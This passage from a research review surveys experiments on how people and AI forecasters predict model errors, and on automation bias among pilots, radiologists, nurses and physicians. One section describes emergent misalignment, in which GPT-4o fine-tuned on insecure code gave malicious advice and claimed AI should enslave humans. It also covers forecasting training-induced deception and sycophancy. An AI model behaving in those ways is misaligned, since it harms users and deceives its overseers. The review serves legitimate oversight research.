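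A score of 36% is below the 50% expected from guessing in a yes/no task. Each figure rests on 100 questions, and guessing would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time, so many participants must have had a definite expectation that turned out to be wrong. They may have expected the model to answer correctly when it didn't, or to repeat its first answer. Their written reasons show that many did expect a repeat when the follow-up was close to the original, but that some were unsure when a condition had changed.

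Participants' own answers would help distinguish these possibilities, but Hong and Roth did not record them. He, Shorrer and Xia recorded people's choices as well as their predictions, but the economic problems in their study had no correct answers.

### Experts' forecasts of what training will do

Most participants so far have been students, volunteers or online workers with little experience of the model. AI researchers also have to predict how models will behave, including how training on new data will change them.

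In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

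Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Evans described the survey in posts quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the findings. Respondents read a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's mention of Hitler and its hostility to humans. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called it a "little survey" and said people had not expected the result.

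Mixing real and invented results was a good precaution because it kept respondents from adjusting their judgements to fit what had happened. After publication, some people said the finding was obvious, and Evans replied by citing the survey.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, treats the experts' surprise as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment". It is less clear that the experts were surprised because they assumed the model would behave as it should. An expert can expect a model to go wrong and still be surprised by how it does. One person quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment* had expected the training to weaken the model's general abilities and make it volunteer to hack things, which developers wouldn't want either. The survey also concerned results that the team already found surprising, so it can't show how often experts' forecasts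 fail.

Later work makes it harder to say what the experts should have predicted. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found that it was very sensitive to minor details of the training data. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data, and the quick recovery no longer held once the researchers evened out those lengths. Someone who expected a different result from Betley's experiment might have been right about a slightly different dataset.

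A fair test of forecasting needs many training runs, including runs in which nothing goes wrong. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, with more than 5,000 questions, though its forecasters were AI systems rather than people. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The failure increased in only about 22% of the test questions, so a forecaster who always predicted no increase, the equivalent of the always-correct baseline, would be right about 78% of the time.

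Chen and colleagues therefore also made a version in which the failure increased in half the cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% on it and Fable 5 scored 51.0%, no better than guessing. They also measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the 17 leading models they tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves scored 0.448. This measure is unaffected by whether a forecaster's probabilities are too low overall. The poor scores therefore show that the models could hardly tell harmful datasets from harmless ones, but not whether the models were too optimistic.

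A more structured method scored 0.801. An AI auditor searches the dataset for harmful patterns, and another step rates how coherently and how broadly the data push a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these two ratings with how common the failure is across other training runs and how often the target model showed it before training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 when given the same four pieces of information, though its probabilities were less accurate. Many failures were therefore predictable from evidence available before training, but the models had struggled to extract that evidence when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability.

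These results are limited evidence about oversight. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in open conversation. It is also still unknown how well human experts would do on the same questions.

### AI simulators that do the task themselves

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human participants, though the models may be a poor substitute. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. On questions that both answered, the AI judge's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

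Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, investigated how language models predict a text classifier's outputs. They balanced correct and incorrect outputs, so the always-correct baseline was again 50%. In one condition, the models received only a task description and the label names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, yet they scored above 70% on several datasets. By the same calculation as for Hase and Bansal's students, the models must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors on those datasets.

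The simulators can't have learned those errors from the classifier's outputs, because they hadn't seen any of them. The same texts probably misled both. Some of the official labels may also have been doubtful, so that two sensible readers would disagree with them in the same way. Either way, a simulator could earn a high score by labelling each text itself and making some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

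Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly predict the correct label rather than the classifier's output. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the correct labels nearly 100% of the time, whatever information they received. On other datasets, adding examples or explanations often left their predictions unchanged. Explanations helped most on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the right label is hard to find directly. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

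The idea that the simulators solve the task directly is still a hypothesis. Explanations produced small but statistically significant improvements for most simulators, so Poché and colleagues do not conclude that the simulators ignored them. The tests also covered only fairly small language models, which answered without a separate reasoning step, and larger ones might make more use of what they learn about a classifier. On the IMDB reviews, though, the simulators' predictions almost exactly matched those of someone making the correctness assumption.

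One possible remedy is to replace the label names with codes such as "Class_1", so that a simulator has to learn from examples what each code means. But the researchers found that an "explanation" giving only the name behind each code scored higher than every real explanation, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

This makes it harder to use a language model to check whether people had enough information to predict a model's errors. If the language model predicts errors that people miss, it may have learned something from the examples, or it may just be prone to the same errors. Researchers can find out by also testing it without the examples. Hase and Bansal's students may likewise have learned much less about the classifier from their 16 examples than their 69.7% on the forward test suggests, because some simulators scored close to that with no information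 about the classifier.

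## Experiments on where people expect AI to succeed or fail

Overseers usually form a view of what a system is good at rather than predict each of its outputs. They use that view to decide which tasks to give it and which results to check. Several experiments have measured these beliefs by asking people how likely a system is to get something right.

### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge a model from a small sample of its work. In their survey, a participant read a question, for example about metabolism, and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw a model's answer to a different question, perhaps about chemistry, and revised the estimate. The survey did not name the model. The change in belief is

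Δ = *b*(*x* | *x*′) − *b*(*x*)

where *b*(*x*) is the first estimate for the metabolism question *x*, and *b*(*x* | *x*′) is the estimate after seeing the answer to the chemistry question *x*′. The researchers call the rule that produces the revised estimate the human generalization function.

The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions for language models. For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimates. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used it to choose most of the later ones. They collected 18,972 examples. On 492 pairs kept for testing, BERT ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple method that used only whether the model's answer was right. People therefore seem to generalise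 in fairly regular ways.

Some of these patterns resemble how a teacher might judge a student. According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). If a model answers a basic question about colour correctly, people's confidence in its ability to answer chemistry questions stays about the same, but a wrong answer is more likely to change it.

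This way of judging can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do arithmetic but no other maths, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user might correctly conclude that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the stronger one can do any maths. If the user then gives the weaker model 30 arithmetic questions and the stronger one ten questions of each kind, the weaker model will get them all right and the stronger one will get ten wrong.

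How much this matters depends on how serious a mistake is. If a wrong answer counts *α* times as heavily as a right one, a user should give the model a question only when they think its chance of success is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, *α* is 4, so the threshold is 80%. Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs would match the models' actual successes and failures at different thresholds. The table gives three of them, and higher scores are better.

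| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A person who sees a larger model do well on one question expects more of it on other questions, including ones it will get wrong.

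However, the difference at the 99% threshold is small. At that threshold, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. People would therefore give both Alpaca and GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions they fail, with GPT-4 only a point or two higher. The score also adjusts for how often each model fails, so GPT-4's users could still see fewer errors overall. The beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer, so they may not match the beliefs of people who have used these models for weeks.

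### Projecting human difficulty

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) offer an explanation of why people generalise like this. In their model, people assume that an AI has a single level of ability in a subject such as maths, and that its chance of success on a task rises with that ability and falls with the task's difficulty. They therefore treat success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one as strong evidence of low ability. Standardised tests rate students in much the same way.

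These assumptions are reasonable if the person knows which tasks are hard for the AI. Human projection happens when they substitute what is hard for people. The difficulty they attribute to a task is

*δ̃* = *λδ*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*δ*ₐ

where *δ*ₕ is its difficulty for people, *δ*ₐ is its difficulty for the AI, and *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Someone with *λ* = 1 judges the AI's difficulty entirely by human difficulty.

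To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT would succeed. They gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty.

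In the main experiment, 911 people tried ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups could earn money for accurate estimates. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Problems | Estimate for a random person | Estimate for ChatGPT | ChatGPT's actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 85% | 90% | 80% |
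| Hardest | 30% | 65% | 80% |

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, which almost exactly matched its actual accuracy. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, as human projection predicts. Although 43% of the individual estimates were exactly 100%, only 3% of participants gave that figure every time, as someone certain that ChatGPT was always correct would have done.

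A participant who gives ChatGPT a 65% chance of solving a hard problem may still be making the correctness assumption, in which case they would predict none of its errors in a simulation test. Human projection would instead affect which answers they check. They would check answers to hard problems closely and skip those to easy ones, even though ChatGPT was equally likely to be wrong on both.

Difficulty also explained only about 12% of the variation in estimates for ChatGPT, compared with 39% for people. As problems got harder, estimates for ChatGPT fell about half as fast as estimates for people. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that much of this difference comes from participants' higher opinion of ChatGPT's ability, rather than from their only partly projecting human difficulty onto it. Estimates for people from the 10% of participants most optimistic about them fell at nearly the same rate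 as estimates for ChatGPT.

In another part of the experiment, participants learned whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their estimate for a different, difficult one. They raised it more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. The first problem's difficulty had a weaker effect after failures than after successes.

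### When difficulty matters less

People do not always assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and a teammate's. The teammate was either another person or an AI system, and the researchers chose human and AI teammates with similar accuracy.

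Kelly and colleagues analysed the participants' estimates with item response theory, a statistical method used to score exams. In its simplest form, a score depends on *a* − *d*, where *a* is the test-taker's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the questions. They fitted this formula to the participants' estimates to estimate how able each participant thought the teammate was and how difficult they thought the questions were for it.

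Out of 12 questions, participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more right than they did, and the other person 0.8 more. When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they expected less of the other person but about the same of the AI. If they had been projecting their own difficulties, they would have lowered both estimates. People may think a machine can look up trivia but has to work out maths. This high and fairly constant expectation comes closer to the correctness assumption than any other result on beliefs about competence, although expecting an AI to beat you at trivia is a weaker belief than expecting it to be right every time.

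Participants also expected the AI's abilities in the four subjects to rise and fall together more than a person's would. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. A user makes a similar mistake when they see a model do multivariable calculus and trust it with all maths. But a statistical model with a separate ability for each subject fitted participants' estimates better than one with a single ability, so participants did distinguish somewhat between subjects.

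An experiment with newer systems casts more doubt on projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of either easier or harder tasks. People used it less after seeing more errors, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. A difference too small to detect might still exist, especially since difficulty also had a fairly weak effect after failures in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. People may also keep using a tool whose ability they have come to doubt if doing the work themselves is tedious.

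Projecting human difficulty onto a model is not always a mistake. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models did better on experiments that people had rated as easier to predict, but the models' own ratings of difficulty and confidence were poor guides to their accuracy. An overseer who used the human ratings to choose which of these predictions to check would have chosen roughly the right ones.

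### Underestimating AI

Participants underestimated ChatGPT on hard maths problems, and people can also lose confidence in a good system because its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a user's question to the closest one in a library and displays an answer that humans have vetted. When it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

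The researchers found five pairs of real failures in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as more reasonable. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two failures. Half of the participants saw the more reasonable failures and half saw the less reasonable ones. Estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further among those who saw the less reasonable failures. In that group, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3% had used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but these were only about 6 and 15 people.

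Dewey was useful most of the time, so people who gave up on it because of an odd mistake were probably underestimating it. People lose less trust in a system after an error that a person might have made than after a bizarre one, even when both do equal harm. Overseers could therefore trust a system whose errors look human for longer than they should.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) discusses older evidence that people underrate algorithms. In experiments from 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, preferred human forecasts even though the algorithm's were better on average. But these participants decided only once whether to use the algorithm, and did not learn how their choice turned out. In later experiments, people who made many such decisions with feedback used AI advice more selectively, and in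 one experiment their strategy was close to the best possible.

### Learning where a system fails

If people expect correct behaviour only because they have not yet seen enough errors, practice should improve their predictions. Bansal and colleagues used their assembly-line game to test what makes an AI's errors easy to learn. Players could not solve the task themselves, so they could do well only by learning when the AI failed.

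Players earned more when the error boundary was simple. For example, it was easier to learn that Marvin failed on red squares than that it failed on red squares and small circles. They also did worse when each object had more visible features, because this gave them more possible patterns to consider.

The errors also had to be consistent. When Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the pattern, players improved with practice, even if it got some of those objects right. In the hardest condition, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on 15% of the others. Players hardly improved there, and only about half of their decisions were the best ones. This may be partly because they had little to gain. Accepting a verdict on an object outside the pattern earned, on average,

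4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15 = 1 cent

compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed on such objects. Even a player who had worked out the pattern would have had little reason to accept those verdicts.

Players improved when the errors followed a pattern, which suggests they had been making a reasonable bet and not relying on habit. But the study probably overstates how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude careless ones.

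Learning was less complete in the trivia experiment. Two-thirds of Kelly and colleagues' participants saw their teammate's actual score after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person. They also hadn't fully learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses, as their estimates for each subject stayed too close to the AI's overall average. However, each subject came up in only four sets, which gave participants little evidence for correcting a strong expectation.

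Making an AI seem less human may help people learn. In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose either an AI or a random person to solve each of 60 maths problems, and after each choice they saw whether the answer was right. Half were grade-school problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each kind, so the best strategy was to use it only for the high-school problems.

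For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan and had a humanlike logo. The other 58 used the same AI, but it was called "black box" and described without any reference to a human being. After the 60 problems, participants chose who would solve a final batch of each kind of problem. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both kinds, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fifty-five percent of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the black-box group.

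Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people who project human difficulty onto AI draw all-or-nothing conclusions, such as assuming that an AI that beats people at high-school problems must also beat them at grade-school ones. Their mathematical model implies that someone who projects completely would never settle on using the AI for just one kind of problem. Yet more than half of the Morgan group settled on doing that, which suggests that most people project only partly or can learn to stop.

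The evidence for the black-box effect is also mixed. The 309 people in an earlier sample, who did not see the labels "grade school" and "high school", were also less likely to choose the black box for everything, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them misjudged which problems were harder for people.

Outside the laboratory, people may see no sign of which tasks a system will fail on. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. If an overseer can't tell such tasks apart beforehand, feedback on one will do little to help them predict how the system will perform on the next.

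### What people think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answer with the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to that answer. Users do not normally see this probability. Participants read the model's explanation as well as the question, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

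The researchers looked for two differences between people and models. The calibration gap concerns whether confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. To measure it, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k* and *N* is the total. This expected calibration error is zero when confidence is perfectly calibrated. The discrimination gap concerns whether people give right answers higher estimates than wrong ones. It uses the same measure as Chen and colleagues' tests of forecasting, in which guessing scores 0.5.

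People were worse than the models on both measures. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, while people scored about 0.59 or 0.60. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

This overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers selected them to cover all levels of model confidence about equally, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who had seen these models do better elsewhere would have seemed overconfident even if their expectations were sensible for everyday use. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because it depends on which answers people trusted more, not on their overall trust in the models.

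Participants' lack of knowledge explains much of it. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they could not have identified many errors even if they had expected them.

In a second experiment, participants gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", which is evidence against a fixed belief that the model is right. But longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so an overseer can become more confident in a system just because it writes more.

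Many errors would be hard to find even with perfect access to a model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model with well-calibrated confidence that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Using that confidence to cut the error rate to 5% would mean discarding more than half of the correct answers. An overseer who misses such errors is therefore not necessarily biased.

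### Whether newer models change the picture

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and some of their results are out of date. Current models would make few mistakes on the school maths problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used. If people still gave AI a 65% chance of solving the hardest ones, they would underestimate it by much more than participants did in 2023, and their 90% estimate for the easiest would no longer be too high. On tasks like these, projection now leads mainly to unnecessary checking, and the correctness assumption gives nearly perfect predictions.

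But newer models can still fail where people don't expect it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes AI abilities as still "jagged" and says people's intuitions about where systems will struggle are unreliable. It proposes predicting success by comparing a system's measured abilities with what a task demands. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring their own work, so success on one task is weaker evidence of success on the next than it would be for a human. Neither argument rests on measurements of what people expect of current models, and the results in *SciPredict* show that human judgements of difficulty can still be useful in some fields.

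Existing research also makes it hard to tell whether people's expectations have kept up. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies by researchers at LMU Munich, found that the field uses the term "mental model" inconsistently and measures mental models in many ways. For example, Bansal and colleagues inferred players' beliefs from whether they accepted Marvin's verdicts, while Kelly and colleagues asked for expected scores. A difference between an old result and a new one could therefore come from a change in the people, the AI or the method. Repeating Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with a current model would avoid this problem, provided the model got enough tasks wrong, both among those people find easy and among those they find hard.

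## Experiments in which people check advice that is sometimes wrong

Experiments on how people check a system's output have a longer history than simulation tests. In these experiments, participants do a task with advice from an automated system, and the researchers make some of that advice wrong.

### Wrong instructions and missing warnings

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both parts of automation bias, which are following wrong advice and missing what the system did not flag. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone.

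In the task Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, participants used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Participants knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking them.

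Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Participants with the aid also followed its six wrong instructions 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

The aid still helped overall because it was right about most events. Its users responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the group without it. Relying on it was therefore fairly reasonable for anyone too busy with the joystick to watch the gauges. But participants with the aid steered no better than those without it, which suggests that they were not giving up checks in order to steer better.

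Participants also didn't think the aid was perfect. Afterward, they guessed on average that about 82% of its instructions had been right, when the true figure was 94%. Those who guessed that more of the instructions were wrong also followed fewer wrong ones. (Skitka describes the opposite relationship in her text, but the correlations in her table have this sign.) Doubting the aid may have led them to check it, or they may have discovered its mistakes by checking.

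Skitka then tested whether people ignore other evidence when a computer contradicts it. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and generally believed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Participants given scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant didn't prefer the computer either, but they leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator probably followed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and dismissed the readings.

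That leaves open why they did not look. They may have been busy, as the attention account suggests, or they may have assumed there was nothing to find.

Experiments with pilots give slight support to the second explanation. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The same pilots later said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who assumes a warning is correct might well fill in the signs that should go with it. But the pilots gave these descriptions afterward, so they may have added the missing cues only when they had to explain their actions.

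### Doctors and nurses with misleading predictions

In the simulator, anyone who looked at the gauges could see the right answer, but a doctor reading a scan has to work it out. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

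| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023) gives the group sizes and reports that the most experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job. Experience helped, as the lack-of-skill account predicts, but even this group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

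The difference between the last two columns combines any harm done by wrong advice with any benefit from right advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with readings done without AI, so the two effects can't be separated. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the right suggestions raised it by 40 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 20.

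The radiologists also had some reason to trust the suggestions. A person who starts with no idea how accurate a system is, and then sees it get ten cases right in a row, can reasonably estimate the chance of another success as

(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 92%

After that, though, the suggestions were right only 70% of the time. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that this error rate is far higher than that of systems used in clinics, and that nobody's health depended on the readings. Sánchez also describes a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women, in which radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 under standard reading. A radiologist who learned to rely on that system would usually have been right to do so.

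Two smaller experiments did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the comparison suggests that the false reports misled readers who were less able to judge the scans themselves.

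The other experiment concerned cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Sánchez reports that ten British breast-screening readers typically found 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye tracking showed that readers looked less at cases the AI had wrongly marked as clear. Like the students in the flight simulator, they seem to have missed things because they did not look for them. The set of images was small and contained unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary screening.

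Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the results of an experiment described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention. The researchers measured performance by how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

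With the most accurate AI predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than alone. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse, and consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. These figures cover only the best and worst predictions, so they don't describe the AI's usual effect. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and nurses who saw its predictions got those cases wrong too.

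Morey and colleagues' analysis suggests that the nurses could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that seeing a prediction changed how they thought about the patient. They say that the nurses were not putting in less effort or consciously leaving the decision to the AI. Adding notes that pointed out the relevant vital signs made little difference. If this analysis is right, people can be misled without assuming that the AI is correct. A nurse who sees a predicted risk of 10% may think of harmless explanations for a racing heart while believing that she is making up her own mind.

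### An AI that stops working

Overseers also need to notice when a system that used to work well breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a breakdown with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been right 96% of the time in its developers' tests.

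The researchers had edited the recommendations so that they were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. With the last ten, participants also saw a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the recommendation, a method called cognitive forcing.

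Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI would have been alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the second group had been before seeing its recommendations. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, 58% accuracy means that participants followed 42% of its recommendations. They would have made some of these mistakes without the AI. The mismatched pictures are unlikely to explain the fall, since the answers people gave before seeing the AI's recommendation did not become significantly less accurate.

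Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterward that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so more people may have sensed the change without reporting it.

In the group that answered first, participants had also become less confident in their first answers by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated accuracy of 96% led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

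If so, the 96% figure served as a picture of what the system should do, and participants held on to it when the system stopped doing it. But the figure was also evidence, and anyone who believed it had good reason to give way. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

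0.96 × 0.25 / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 89%

On these assumptions, the physician should stick to her own answer only if she is more than 96% sure of it.

The same assumptions also imply how often the two should disagree, and this is where a careful physician could have noticed the problem.

| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 96%, as stated | 2.7 |
| 90%, first block | 3.0 |
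| 60%, second block | 4.5 |
| 50%, third block | 5.0 |
| 0%, fourth block | 7.5 |

If the AI were as accurate as stated, there would be less than a 1% chance of this physician disagreeing with it seven or more times in ten. Someone betting reasonably would have stopped trusting it by the end of the last block. A person who keeps assuming that the AI is right has to explain the disagreements another way, and the obvious explanation is that she is bad at listening to hearts. That matches the early loss of confidence, which is the best evidence for the correctness assumption in any of these experiments.

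This is still not strong evidence. There were only ten recordings, and nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, so many of them may have had good reason to doubt their hearing. All participants also received the same 96% figure. Without a group that received a lower figure or none, we can't tell how much of their trust came from the figure.

Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that difference is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. The lack of any benefit is more informative, because answering first should have protected people if they followed wrong advice only because seeing it affected how they heard the recording. Participants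 instead changed answers they had already given, which suggests that they thought the AI knew better.

The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The experiment also differed from ordinary clinical work. Participants had no patient to examine and little other information, and a real fault would rarely make a system wrong every time. Subtler faults would presumably be even harder to notice. The researchers collected the data between October 2023 and May 2024, and doctors who have used AI since then may react differently.

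### Help that spreads the model's mistakes

An AI can also influence its overseers without telling them which answer it prefers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to AI safety. Raters judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was being deceptive.

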